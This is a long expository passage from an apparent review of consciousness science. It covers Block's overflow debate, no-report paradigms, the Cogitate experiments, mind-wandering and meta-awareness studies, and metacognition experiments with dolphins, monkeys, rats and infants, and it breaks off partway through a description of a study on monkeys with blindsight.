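As in Sperling's experiment, people could handle more letters at the short delay. The team had predicted that people would also be more confident, a sign of inflation, but they were slightly less confident. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than after eight seconds. The team concluded that people have less conscious access to iconic memory than to the more durable kind.

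That conclusion assumes that good self-monitoring is a sign of consciousness, but people can see clearly and still judge their own answers badly. The result is reasonable evidence that people cannot easily access the surplus letters, but Block already accepts that they do not access most of them.

Inflation may also be compatible with rich experience. The observer may overestimate how much information she has from the edge of her vision but be right about how things look to her. Her experience would then be rich because of how her brain interprets a poor signal. That would not help Block, whose argument depends on the brain having the detailed information.

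### Is the question testable?

In 2011 Cohen and Dennett argued that no experiment could show that experience occurs without any access. They asked readers to imagine a perfect experiment in which surgeons disconnect the colour area of a man's brain from the areas responsible for attention, memory and speech, but leave its input from the eyes intact. When he looks at a red apple, the colour area responds exactly as it would in anyone else, but he says that he sees an apple without any colour.

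One of Cohen and Dennett's targets was Lamme's **recurrent processing theory**, which holds that feedback within the sensory areas is enough for experience. The theory implies that the man is experiencing red, even though he denies it, can't remember it, and isn't affected by it in anything he does. Since nothing he could do would count as evidence either way, they concluded that theories which separate experience from all function are outside science.

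The example is a serious problem for a theory that relies on such cases, but Block's evidence is different. Phillips points out in *In defense of a distinction* that the claim that an experience could not possibly influence behaviour is much stronger than the claim that it can occur without access in Block's sense. Sperling's participants could have reported any of the letters if the tone had cued them.

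Defenders of the theories that Cohen and Dennett attack can make two replies. First, scientists often accept conclusions about things they can't observe, such as the inside of a black hole, because a theory that works well elsewhere implies them. If a theory of experience correctly predicted what happens in everyone who can talk about their experience, it would be reasonable to apply it to the man with the disconnected colour area. Second, the claim that he has no experience of red is no easier to test. Cohen and Dennett's argument is therefore a good reason to be cautious about what he experiences, but not to conclude that he experiences nothing.

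In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose settling the question by changing Block's definitions. They would call a state conscious only if it has content of a kind that could be felt and other systems in the brain access it. If either condition is missing, they call the processing unconscious. They hope this will reconcile theories that focus on the sensory areas with theories that focus on reasoning and attention.

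Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because it rules out by definition the cases that Block thinks may exist. Anyone who still wanted to discuss them would need a new term. Mudrik and colleagues may also concede more than they seem to, because they require only "at least a minimal influence" on thought or behaviour. Raising your voice over the drill would meet that requirement, but Block does not count it as access. So a state could meet their condition for access and still be what Block calls experience without access.

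### Watching people who do not report

Most searches for the brain activity behind experience compare moments when people say they saw something with moments when they say they didn't. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, argues that this comparison can mislead because people must introspect to report an experience. He treats introspection as a special kind of metacognition. Any brain activity it requires will accompany every reported experience, so researchers may mistake that activity for the basis of the experience itself. If Michel is right, some supposed findings about experience are about self-monitoring instead.

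**No-report paradigms** are meant to avoid this problem. Researchers infer what people perceive from signs such as eye movements, without asking them. The method works well with *binocular rivalry*, in which each eye gets a different picture. People usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although the pictures themselves don't change.

In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people patterns that drifted in opposite directions. A person's eyes involuntarily follow whichever pattern they are seeing and then jump back, so the experimenters could detect switches in perception from eye movements, as well as from changes in pupil size. When participants pressed buttons to report the switches, the eye measures matched the button presses, and brain scans showed activity at the back of the brain, in the parietal lobe and in the frontal lobe. When participants only watched,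 activity persisted at the back of the brain and in the parietal lobe, but the difference in the frontal lobe disappeared. Frässle's team concluded that the frontal activity came from introspection and reporting, not from the switch in what people saw.

This fits Block's view that experience does not need the frontal lobe, but he does not think the no-report method is good enough. In a 2019 paper he objected that people may go on thinking about what they see when nobody asks them to report it, especially if they are lying in a scanner with nothing else to do. Frontal activity in these experiments might then come from thinking about the picture.

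Mudrik and colleagues say that frontal activity typically drops a great deal when participants don't have to report what they see, but that most such studies still find activity linked with conscious vision in parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex. Defenders of global workspace theory can cite this as support. Block can answer that the remaining activity came from the participants' thinking.

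Block proposes preventing the thinking as well as the report. He cites a 2015 experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues in which each eye saw a different set of moving dots, so similar that people did not notice when their perception switched between them. Almost no frontal activity accompanied the switches. But if people could not tell that anything had changed, a critic may doubt that their experience changed. The more thoroughly an experimenter removes access, the less evidence there is that experience remains. Even Frässle's eye measures count as signs of experience only because they agreed with people's reports.

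### The Cogitate experiments

The Cogitate Consortium also studied people who mostly did not have to report what they saw when it tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). The team scanned 120 of the 256 participants with functional MRI and recorded magnetic signals from another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

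Participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented characters one at a time, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two targets. They could see every picture clearly, but many were irrelevant to the task, so participants had no reason to report them. Supporters of the two theories agreed on three main predictions.

| Prediction about | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
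|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries what people see | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects; only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout; the front had a burst at the start but none of the predicted bursts at the end |
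| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the areas for faces or objects, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one found the brief link |

The biggest problem for global workspace theory was the missing burst of activity when the picture vanished. People start to experience a blank screen at that point, so the workspace should be updated. The electrodes were sensitive enough to detect a burst in visual areas when the picture vanished, but none of the 655 in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern. For integrated information theory, the biggest problem was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex. Its supporters blame poor coverage, since that analysis used only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

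The finding about faces is a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts every detail of what people experience, because people presumably experienced which way each face was turned, and the prefrontal cortex carried little or no sign of it. The finding doesn't show that any experience went unaccessed, though a believer in overflow might see it as support. Participants could have reported the direction if asked, the workspace also includes areas outside the prefrontal cortex, and a scanner can miss information that is there.

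Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. The workspace theorists' reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, says that the experiment confirmed several of their predictions, including a burst of prefrontal activity after a picture appears, regardless of the picture's duration or relevance to the task. It also objects that every picture was visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why there was no burst when the picture disappeared, which both sides had agreed in advance would count against the theory. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture given after the results, still presents ignition as a key prediction.

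The consortium's second experiment did include things that people failed to see. Participants played an absorbing video game while faces and objects sometimes appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused and participants said whether they had just seen something (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*). The team trained a program to distinguish "seen" from "unseen" trials by participants' brain signals, then used it to label the trials on which participants weren't asked.

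Two brain signals accompanied seeing whether or not people had to report it, one at about 220 to 270 milliseconds and the other at about 320 to 550. A later wave called the P3b, which workspace theorists had treated as a mark of conscious access, appeared only when people had to report. The game also partly answers Block's objection, because players are too busy to think much about the background. But the program had learned from reports and labelled trials by their brain signals, so it would tend to find the signals it had learned to detect. Its labels are reliable only if seeing looks the same in the brain when people don't have to report it.

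*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice.

### What would count as evidence?

Good evidence for experience without access would have to show that a person experienced something specific, not just that their brain registered it, and that they had no access to it at the time. Sperling's experiment comes close to showing the lack of access but doesn't settle whether people had the specific experience. An experiment with sounds was designed to test both.

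Eisenkoeck (2023), in *Cognitive psychology*, describes how Yoni Amir and colleagues played people a mixture of sounds, sometimes including pink noise, a steady hiss like heavy rain. The researchers then gradually switched off the other sounds until only the noise was left. Some people said they could hear nothing, but noticed a change when the noise stopped. Afterwards they could judge what the noise had been like. Amir's team argued that these people had been experiencing the noise all along without knowing it.

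This is better evidence than the drill, because the experimenters knew when the noise was playing and questioned people before it stopped. A second experiment was designed to rule out the possibility that people were only reacting to the sudden silence, or had processed the noise unconsciously. The main remaining doubt is the same as for Sperling's tone. The ear has its own short-lived memory, and the silence might have drawn people's attention to a trace of the noise that they had not experienced until then. Liad Mudrik, one of the experimenters, later proposed the definition on which a state without access is not conscious.

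A next step would be to record people's brains while the noise is still playing. Suppose researchers had already found activity that occurs when people say they hear the noise and disappears when they are truly deaf to it. If the same activity occurred in people who denied hearing anything and later described the noise correctly, that would be a strong reason to think they had heard it. Global workspace theorists could still say that the activity is only a first stage, which becomes an experience when the workspace takes it up. To answer them, a theory of experience would need to have made other successful predictions about cases where people *can* report what they experience.

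## Can a person have an experience without noticing it?

The people in Amir's experiment may have heard a hiss that they could not report. A more ordinary case is a reader who realises that she has taken in nothing from the last page. Her eyes kept moving along the lines while she planned a holiday. She had access to her plans all along, since she was comparing flights and prices, but she lacked reflection, because she had not noticed that she was thinking about them.

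Reflection also differs from confidence. She could have said how sure she was that the morning flight was cheaper without noticing that she had stopped following the story.

The psychologist Jonathan Schooler calls reflection *meta-awareness*. On his account, people have experiences continuously while awake but only occasionally take stock of them, by forming a new representation of what they are experiencing. Chin and Schooler (2009), in *Meta-Awareness*, compare the mind to a plane on autopilot whose pilot sometimes has to take over. People adjust their voices to the noise in a room without thinking about it, which is procedural metacognition, but someone wearing headphones will shout unless she pays attention to her own volume. Taking stock uses attention, so it is usually better to do without it.

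The rarity of reflection is no evidence against Rosenthal's theory, because his higher-order thoughts are normally unconscious.

### Lapses and mistranslations

Schooler thinks reflection can fail in two ways. One is a lapse, in which a person has an experience but does not notice it until later, if at all. Mind wandering is the standard example, but people can also overlook their feelings. When researchers prompted people at intervals during the day, many of the most enjoyable moments came when they were absorbed in something difficult. Chin and Schooler think such people are too absorbed to notice that they are happy.

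In a mistranslation, a person takes stock of her experience but gets it wrong, perhaps because she has a mistaken theory about it. Most people believe that their eyes rise and then fall with a ball as they catch it. Their eyes do move this way when they watch someone else make a catch, but catchers keep the ball at a constant visual angle. This is good evidence that people describe themselves from theory, but the mistake is about their eye movements, and they may be right about how catching a ball feels.

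Mistranslation is especially likely when people put an experience into words. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a face, then asked some of them to describe it in detail while others did an unrelated verbal task. Those who described the face were considerably worse at picking it out from similar ones. Psychologists call this **verbal overshadowing**. Researchers later found similar effects for colours, voices and wine. Ordinary wine drinkers remembered a wine less well after describing it, but trained wine writers, who have the vocabulary, remembered it better.

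Describing a face can make people worse at recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. This is probably because describing something makes people concentrate on separate features, and they go on doing so in the test. If the cause were a description that left out detail and then replaced the memory, describing one face would not make people worse at recognising another face, or even a car, that they saw but did not describe, yet it can. Verbal overshadowing is therefore good evidence that reflecting in words changes how people think, but weaker evidence that their words misrepresented what they had experienced.

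### Catching a wandering mind

Researchers study lapses by combining two ways of detecting them:

1. A participant reads on a screen and presses a key whenever she catches her mind wandering.
2. At unpredictable moments, the program interrupts and asks whether her mind was wandering just then.
3. The key presses count the lapses that she noticed for herself.
4. If she often answers "yes" to the interruptions, or *probes*, the researchers infer that her mind had been wandering without her noticing, because otherwise she would have pressed the key.

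In *Lost in the Sauce*, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009) used this method to test the effects of alcohol. They gave 54 men either vodka and cranberry juice or a placebo of flat tonic water and juice, served in a glass smeared with vodka to make it convincing. The vodka group averaged a blood alcohol level of 0.067%. All the men then had 30 minutes to read up to 34 pages of *War and Peace*, with a probe two to four minutes after each interruption or key press. The researchers excluded four men who had understood very little, leaving 50 in the analysis.

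| | Placebo | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that found the mind wandering | 12% | 25% |
| Average number of "yes" answers to probes | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| Average number of lapses people caught themselves | 1.48 | 1.24 |

When probed, drinkers were mind-wandering 2.09 times as often as the others. The others caught themselves 1.48 times on average, so Sayette's team reasoned that drinkers who were equally good at noticing would have caught themselves about 3.09 times (1.48 × 2.09). The drinkers averaged only 1.24. The team concluded that alcohol makes people's minds wander more and makes them less likely to notice.

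The calculation assumes that alcohol doubled the number of lapses, but it may have made them longer instead. In 24 minutes of reading, three one-minute lapses take up about 12% of the time and three two-minute lapses take up 25%. In both cases, readers who caught half of their lapses would press the key one and a half times on average. Still, a longer lapse is usually one that took longer to notice, so the results suggest that alcohol slows noticing, unless the drinkers' thoughts were more absorbing.

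Sayette and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have caught drinkers' lapses before the drinkers could notice them. This can explain only part of the result. If we count every lapse that a probe interrupted as one the reader would have caught, the drinkers' total rises to 2.76 and the placebo group's to 2.24, so the drinkers' total is still far from double the placebo group's.

### What does a probe detect?

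A person who answers "yes" to a probe about mind wandering may have already noticed it and decided to let it continue. In *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives* (2012), which sampled people's thoughts during daily life, participants had already noticed the wandering in about 60% of cases, and in more than half of those they were willing to carry on. Researchers therefore often ask people directly whether they had noticed, and distinguish *tuning out* (wandering with awareness) from *zoning out* (wandering without it). According to Chin and Schooler, errors on a simple vigilance task are associated with zoning out but not with tuning out.

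Expecting a probe, a question about one's current attention, can change the state it is supposed to measure. In *The Effects of Anticipating Metacognitive Judgments about Mind-Wandering* (2026), people who could see when a probe was coming reported less mind wandering, mainly less of the unintended kind. They also did worse on the task just before the probe, so they were not simply concentrating harder. Preparing to judge their attention probably took some of it away from the task. Unpredictable probes reduce this problem, but participants still know they will have to answer.

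People also infer from their performance whether their minds were wandering. Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, asked 40 people to press a key in time with a flashing square. Every fifth flash, a green or red circle appeared as feedback on their performance, but its colour was random. After a red circle, people were more likely to say that their minds had been wandering. Because bad feedback might have distracted them, in a second experiment, with 111 people, the team secretly delayed some of the squares to make people feel that they had mistimed their response. The pattern was the same. In the first experiment, however, the feedback had no detectable effect on whether people said they had been *aware* of their wandering.

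A third problem is memory. Mathews, Bin Faiz and Brosowsky (2024), in *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?*, had students press a key for every digit they saw except 3. When probed, students could say that they had been off task and remembered their thoughts, or that they had been off task and did not remember them. They gave the second answer to 18–19% of probes, and only this answer correlated with poor performance (r = −0.35). Some of these students may have forgotten their thoughts, which can happen within a second or two, and others may have inferred from their mistakes that they had not been paying attention. Either could produce the correlation even if no student had an experience that they failed to notice at the time.

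So we should not put much trust in any exact figure for how often people's minds wander unnoticed. We can be much more confident that unnoticed wandering happens, because the evidence for it does not depend on probes. A reader may turn several pages while planning a holiday, even though she knows she cannot follow the story at the same time, then catch herself and go back to the last sentence she remembers. If she had noticed earlier, she would probably have gone back earlier. Forgetting cannot easily explain her behaviour, since she can often describe the plans in detail.

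It is less clear what she failed to notice. The philosopher Verena Gottschling objects that Schooler's notion of reflection is underspecified. The reader might have thought "I keep worrying about these flights", which is a thought about her own mind, without noticing that she had stopped reading. People catch their minds wandering by comparing their thoughts with what they meant to be doing, so someone who fails to catch it may still have been reflecting.

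### Overlooking one's own thinking

In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many people concentrating on a video of a ball game failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, the psychologist Adam Morris proposes that people also miss events in their own minds because they are attending to something else, and calls this **internal inattentional blindness**.

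Someone estimating how common murder is may judge by how easily examples come to mind, without being able to say that she did so. Many psychologists conclude that such processes cannot be introspected. Morris thinks some of them, or at least their main steps, are *preconscious*, meaning they would become conscious if she attended to them. But he does not expect anyone to become aware of the computations behind depth perception.

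The reader planning her holiday already had access to her thoughts, but Morris hypothesizes that people usually lack access to these steps. He also admits that "blindness" may be the wrong word, because people might be dimly conscious of the steps but forget them or fail to make anything of them. The same dispute continues about the gorilla.

If Morris is right, people could learn to introspect better. Many forms of therapy and meditation assume this, and people who practise them often report noticing more. Morris regards such reports as weak evidence. People asked to introspect tend to offer explanations and general beliefs instead, and trained interviewers may need half an hour to help someone describe a single moment. Some experimental support comes from Adam Hahn and colleagues, who found that people told to attend to their automatic attitudes could report them accurately, judging by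 a later test of those attitudes.

A person can also learn a correct theory of her own mind from a book, so Morris wants a test that distinguishes noticing from guessing. One of his examples uses the *mere exposure effect*. People come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but usually deny that familiarity influenced them. The test would go roughly like this:

1. Train people to attend to their thoughts, for instance through meditation, without mentioning familiarity.
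2. Show them some unfamiliar pictures repeatedly and ask what affected their preferences.
3. See whether they mention familiarity more often than untrained people do.
4. Repeat the experiment with all the showings of each picture in a row. The effect then disappears, which few people would guess, so anyone who is really noticing the influence should stop reporting it.

Little of this work has been done yet. In the studies pooled in *Investigating the protective effects of mindfulness-based attention training on mind wandering*, training did not reliably improve people's awareness of their mind wandering, but that awareness fell slightly in untrained groups. Training may therefore preserve the ability to notice mind wandering more than it improves it.

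Better evidence for introspection comes from people with no special training. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then to say how they had chosen. They compared these accounts with the process that best explained each person's choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but people were often highly accurate and did better than informed observers. So they were probably not just guessing from their own behaviour, as an observer would have to. In *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) report that people can introspect on three classic visual biases that psychologists had assumed to be inaccessible. These findings weaken the claim that we cannot introspect on our mental processes, but they do not show that attention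 made an unconscious process conscious, because people may have been aware of it all along.

### Is the unconscious only unnoticed?

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, in *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious* (2017), uses Schooler's distinction to argue that there may be no unconscious mental processes at all. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To call a mental process conscious is to say that it is experienced.
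2. To report an experience, a person must also know that she is having it, and this knowledge is a further experience.
3. People can have the first without the second. You were probably not thinking about your breathing a moment ago, but Kastrup thinks you were feeling it. Dreamers have experiences and rarely realise that they are dreaming.
4. So when someone reports nothing, we cannot tell whether she had no experience or had one and did not know it.
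5. The processes that psychologists call unconscious may therefore all be experienced.

Dreams are his best example, since hardly anyone doubts that we experience them. Breathing is a weaker example, because the feeling might begin when we attend to it, just as people might begin to experience the drill when they notice it at noon. Even if we accept both examples, they show only that *some* experiences go unnoticed. Step 5 is about what may be true, and gives no reason to think it is true of, for example, the processes that control pupil size.

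Kastrup also applies the argument to blindsight, suggesting that patients consciously see objects but do not know that they do. He points out that conscious perception involves signals going back and forth between brain areas, and interprets these as an experience and the knowledge of it triggering each other. On his account, damage to the visual cortex interrupts this exchange and leaves only the experience. But Lamme would say that such feedback produces the experience itself, so the signals do not favour Kastrup's reading. Blindsight also differs from breathing, which you can feel as soon as someone mentions it, because G.Y. attended to his blind field for thousands of trials and still often reported nothing.

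Kastrup's other explanation for such cases is that some experiences are cut off from the self that gives reports. He cites people with dissociative identity disorder, who seem to have several personalities. One patient of the psychiatrist Morton Prince had a personality called Sally, who claimed to have been aware of everything that another personality did and thought. If we believe her, a person can have experiences that their usual self cannot report. But that would be a failure of access, not of reflection, and the evidence for it is Sally's own report.

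In Scientific American's *Consciousness Goes Deeper Than You Think*, Kastrup adds that researchers who look for the brain activity behind consciousness may be finding only the activity behind reflection. Michel makes a similar and reasonable complaint about studies that rely on reports, which does not require the much stronger claim that every mental process is experienced. If careful training never improved people's reports, that would count against Morris's hypothesis but not Kastrup's, because Kastrup could say that people still had the experiences and failed to notice them.

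## Do animals and infants monitor their own minds?

A reader can tell an experimenter that her mind has wandered, but animals and babies cannot answer such questions, so people often guess. The LessWrong writer who wanted to keep both words, for instance, thought that babies are very likely conscious but lack metacognition. It is hard to see how an experiment could show that a baby has experiences, but since 1995 psychologists have been testing for metacognition with methods that don't require language.

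### The dolphin's third paddle

In the first of these experiments to be published, J. David Smith and his colleagues trained a bottlenose dolphin to press a left paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle after any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. Tones just under 2,100 Hz were the hardest to classify, and the dolphin often mistook them for the 2,100 Hz tone. The team then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom used it after low tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

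A person who behaved as the dolphin did would probably say she wasn't sure. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Robert Hampton lists three other explanations, none of which requires the dolphin to know anything about its own mind.

| Explanation | What the dolphin may be doing | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cues in the world | Avoiding a range of tones that has seldom earned a reward | Switch to new stimuli and see whether the skill carries over at once |
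| Learned cues in its own behaviour | Pressing the third paddle whenever it notices itself hesitating | Offer the choice before the animal has seen the test |
| Response competition | Pressing the third paddle by default, because nothing draws it strongly to the other two | Offer the choice before or after the test, not during it |

The 1995 experiment had none of these controls, so all three explanations are possible.

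Hampton also distinguishes judgements based on public information from those that only the thinker can make. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes because you know your own training, and the friend could predict this about as well. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do. The animal experiments are most interesting when they rule out all information that an observer could also have used.

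### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Hampton's own experiment, published in 2001, comes closest. Shea and Heyes (2009), in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, describe it in detail:

1. A rhesus monkey saw one of four pictures. The set of pictures changed every day.
2. The screen went blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds.
3. Two flags usually appeared. Touching one led to a test, in which the monkey earned a peanut if he picked out the picture he had seen. Touching the other skipped the test and earned him an ordinary food pellet, which he liked less.
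4. On about a third of trials only the test flag appeared, so he had to take the test.

The monkey skipped more tests after longer delays, but he might only have learned that tests go badly after a long wait. The forced tests were there to check this. Suppose that after a long delay he remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among the four pictures. He will then get 62.5% of forced tests right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25). If he decides by the length of the delay alone, he will get the same share of his chosen tests right, because he is as likely to have forgotten on those trials as on any others. If he skips the test whenever he has forgotten, he will get all his chosen tests right. In the experiment, accuracy fell on forced tests as the delay grew but stayed high on chosen tests.

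This experiment also addresses the explanations in the table. The pictures were new each day, and the monkeys chose before they saw the test, so they could not yet hesitate over an answer. When the experimenters showed no picture, the monkeys overwhelmingly skipped the test. Hampton thinks, tentatively, that introspection is the most likely explanation. A monkey might instead notice from his posture or arousal, for example, whether he is attentive. That would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture triggers the attentive state.

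The evidence about long delays came from a single monkey, but *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that later experiments with rhesus monkeys confirmed the pattern. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), for example, tested memory for the order in which images had appeared. The closer together two images had been in the list, the worse the monkeys did and the more often they declined the test.

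Other well-known experiments are less conclusive. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys will look down a set of tubes for hidden food if they did not see where it went, and usually reach straight for it if they did. But an animal that knows where the food is may fail to look only because it is already reaching. Rhesus monkeys also bet more tokens on their right answers than on their wrong ones, and they carried this skill over from judging pictures to a memory test. However, they took longer to give wrong answers, so they could have based their bets on how slowly they responded.

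Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, reported that models with only simple mechanisms could reproduce the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, replied that such mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly. Smith's side has since gained some support. Giving rhesus monkeys a second task at the same time impairs their ability to decline tests more than it impairs their performance on the tests themselves. This would be surprising if monkeys skipped tests only because no answer came to mind.

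Self-monitoring seems to vary between species. According to *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019), brown capuchin monkeys show it much less readily than rhesus monkeys do, and the evidence is fairly weak for pigeons and dogs but comparatively strong for rats. Hampton warns that some of these differences may reflect how well the tests suit each species.

### Rats that wait

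Adam Kepecs and his colleagues gave rats a mixture of two odours and rewarded them for going to the port that matched the stronger one. The reward came only after several seconds, and a rat could give up and start a new trial. The researchers used the time a rat was willing to wait as its confidence rating.

Rats waited longest after correct choices about easy mixtures, shortest after wrong ones, and in between after difficult mixtures. The waits cannot be a learned response to particular smells, because rats waited longer after choosing correctly than after choosing wrongly about the same mixture. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also predicted whether the choice had been right.

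Signal detection theory can explain this pattern simply. An easy mixture seldom produces strong evidence for the wrong odour, so when a rat gets one wrong, the evidence was probably close to its cut-off. If the rat waits longer when the evidence is further from the cut-off, it will give up soonest after easy mistakes. It then has a usable estimate of its own accuracy without needing any idea of what a mistake is.

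### Infants who ask for help

*Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) adapted the rats' task for infants. Twenty-nine 18-month-olds watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited between 3 and 12 seconds, and pointed to a box. They could then search it, but the toy was in a pocket they could not reach. They searched longer when they had chosen the right box, at least after the shortest delay, the only one at which they clearly did better than chance.

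Infants might search longer after a correct choice simply because they remember the toy's location better, which also makes them choose correctly. Goupil and Kouider answer that search times should then have fallen as the delay grew, and they found no such effect, but with 29 infants they could easily have missed one. Their second experiment is more convincing. The 22 infants could not open the box they chose, so they had to ask a caregiver to open it or reach for the other box. After a short delay, they were more likely to stick with a right choice than with a wrong one.

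In a third experiment, 55 infants aged 12 months looked towards a face that flashed up on one side of a screen. When the face lasted at least 200 milliseconds, mistakes produced a larger brain signal than correct choices. This signal resembled the error signal that Charles and colleagues recorded in adults, but took three or four times as long to appear. Shorter flashes produced no such difference, and neither did the unseen digits in the adult experiment. Based on earlier work, Goupil and Kouider suggest that the infants were conscious only of the longer flashes. But in this experiment "visible" meant that infants looked to the correct side more often than chance, which blindsight patients can also do.

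The best-known infant study is *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016). Eighty infants aged 20 months had to point to the box where an experimenter had hidden a toy. On some trials they watched him hide it, and on others he hid it behind a curtain. Half had learned in training that if they looked at their caregiver, the caregiver would push the correct box forward.

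When infants pointed to a box, those who could ask for help chose correctly 66% of the time, and the others 56%. The infants who could ask made about as many correct choices as the others but fewer wrong ones, so they were mostly asking when they would otherwise have been wrong. If asking had only made the game more exciting, they should have made more correct choices. They also asked more often after longer delays, and more often still when they had not seen where the toy went.

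The infants probably did not learn during the test which trials were less likely to be rewarded, because they had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask for help more often as the session went on. They might have learned in training to ask for help whenever the curtain hid the toy, but they also did better than the control group on trials where they had seen where the toy went (69% against 57%).

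Response competition is harder to exclude, because infants could point or ask for help at the same moment. Goupil's team notes that some infants in the control group also looked at their caregivers, but no more often on difficult trials. But those infants had never learned that looking would help, and an infant who has learned this might look at her caregiver by default when no location comes to mind. The team also left out 51 infants, 21 of them because they would not point to a box during training, so the results may not hold for every 20-month-old.

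Children begin to report doubt explicitly later, and how much later depends on how they are asked. In a 2013 study by Markus Paulus and colleagues, children of three and a half rated their confidence by choosing among five smiley faces. Their choices did not depend on whether they had remembered correctly, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had. More recent work points to a shorter delay. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments – If Asked Appropriately* reports that three-year-olds can judge their own knowledge explicitly when the question is suitable. *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring one year later* links the way toddlers look between possible answers to how well they judge their own memory at three. According to its introduction, it is not known whether infants' requests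 for help are an early form of this later ability.

So it is probably wrong to say that one-year-olds lack metacognition, if the term includes adjusting one's behaviour to one's own reliability. It is much safer to say that babies lack explicit thoughts about their own minds. These experiments did not test newborns.

### Does the monkey know that it has forgotten?

Peter Carruthers accepts most of these results but doesn't call them metacognition. In *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019), he and David Williams explain opting out as an estimate of risk and searching for information as curiosity. On this view, Hampton's monkey in effect asks his memory, "What was on the screen?" If a picture comes to mind, the test seems a good way to get a peanut. If nothing does, the test seems a gamble and the pellet looks better. The monkey thinks about pictures, peanuts and pellets,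 but never about his memory. An animal that looks down a tube wants to know where the food is, but doesn't need the thought "I don't know where the food is". Carruthers and Williams use the strict definition, on which metacognition has to represent other cognition in some way.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees that the monkey has no concept of memory or knowledge, but she argues in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) that he is metacognitive anyway. On her account, animals learn which options are rewarded, but animals and people also learn how far to trust their own processing from cues such as how quickly an answer forms. This learning produces feelings of doubt, which they can act on without describing them.

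Proust cites an experiment in which monkeys classified patterns as sparse or dense and collected tokens for correct answers. A single mistake lost them all their saved tokens. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens, though this caused a delay, and monkeys often did so when they were uncertain. They still had to answer the difficult question after cashing in, so they were not just avoiding difficult patterns. This counts against the simpler accounts based on learned cues, but Carruthers would also expect this behavior, because a monkey that thinks a wrong answer is likely has more to lose when it has more tokens.

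Proust has a better argument against the curiosity explanation. If lack of information makes an animal curious, something must detect that lack, and probably how large it is. Carruthers can say that a mechanism in the animal's brain does this without the animal representing anything about itself. He thinks calling such a mechanism metacognition would trivialise the word, which is the same worry as in the case of keeping one's balance. Proust gives the usual reply, that metacognition serves informational goals and works through conscious feelings. But if it works through conscious feelings, we cannot tell whether a monkey has it without first knowing whether the monkey feels anything, and the experiments measure only its choices.

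Shea and Heyes take a position between the two. An internal state of Hampton's monkey varied with the strength of his memory, regardless of which picture he had seen, and led him to take or skip the test. They think the state's most plausible content is roughly "I have a memory of a visual stimulus", which makes it a representation of his own mind. But they consider this kind of representation very undemanding, since it needs no concepts and a computer has it when it keeps track of its own memory. They conclude that it is not good evidence of consciousness.

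### Monkeys with damaged visual cortex

Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig took a different approach in 1995. They studied monkeys who had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, the damage that causes blindsight in people, and gave them two tasks:

- **Locating.** A light flashed, and the monkey earned food by touching the place where it had been. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even in the field that should have been blind.
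- **Detecting.** On half the training trials a light appeared in the healthy field and the monkey had to touch its position. On the other half no light appeared and it had to touch a box on the screen. Once the monkey had learned this, the experimenters put a light in the blind field on 5% of trials and gave a reward whichever response it made.

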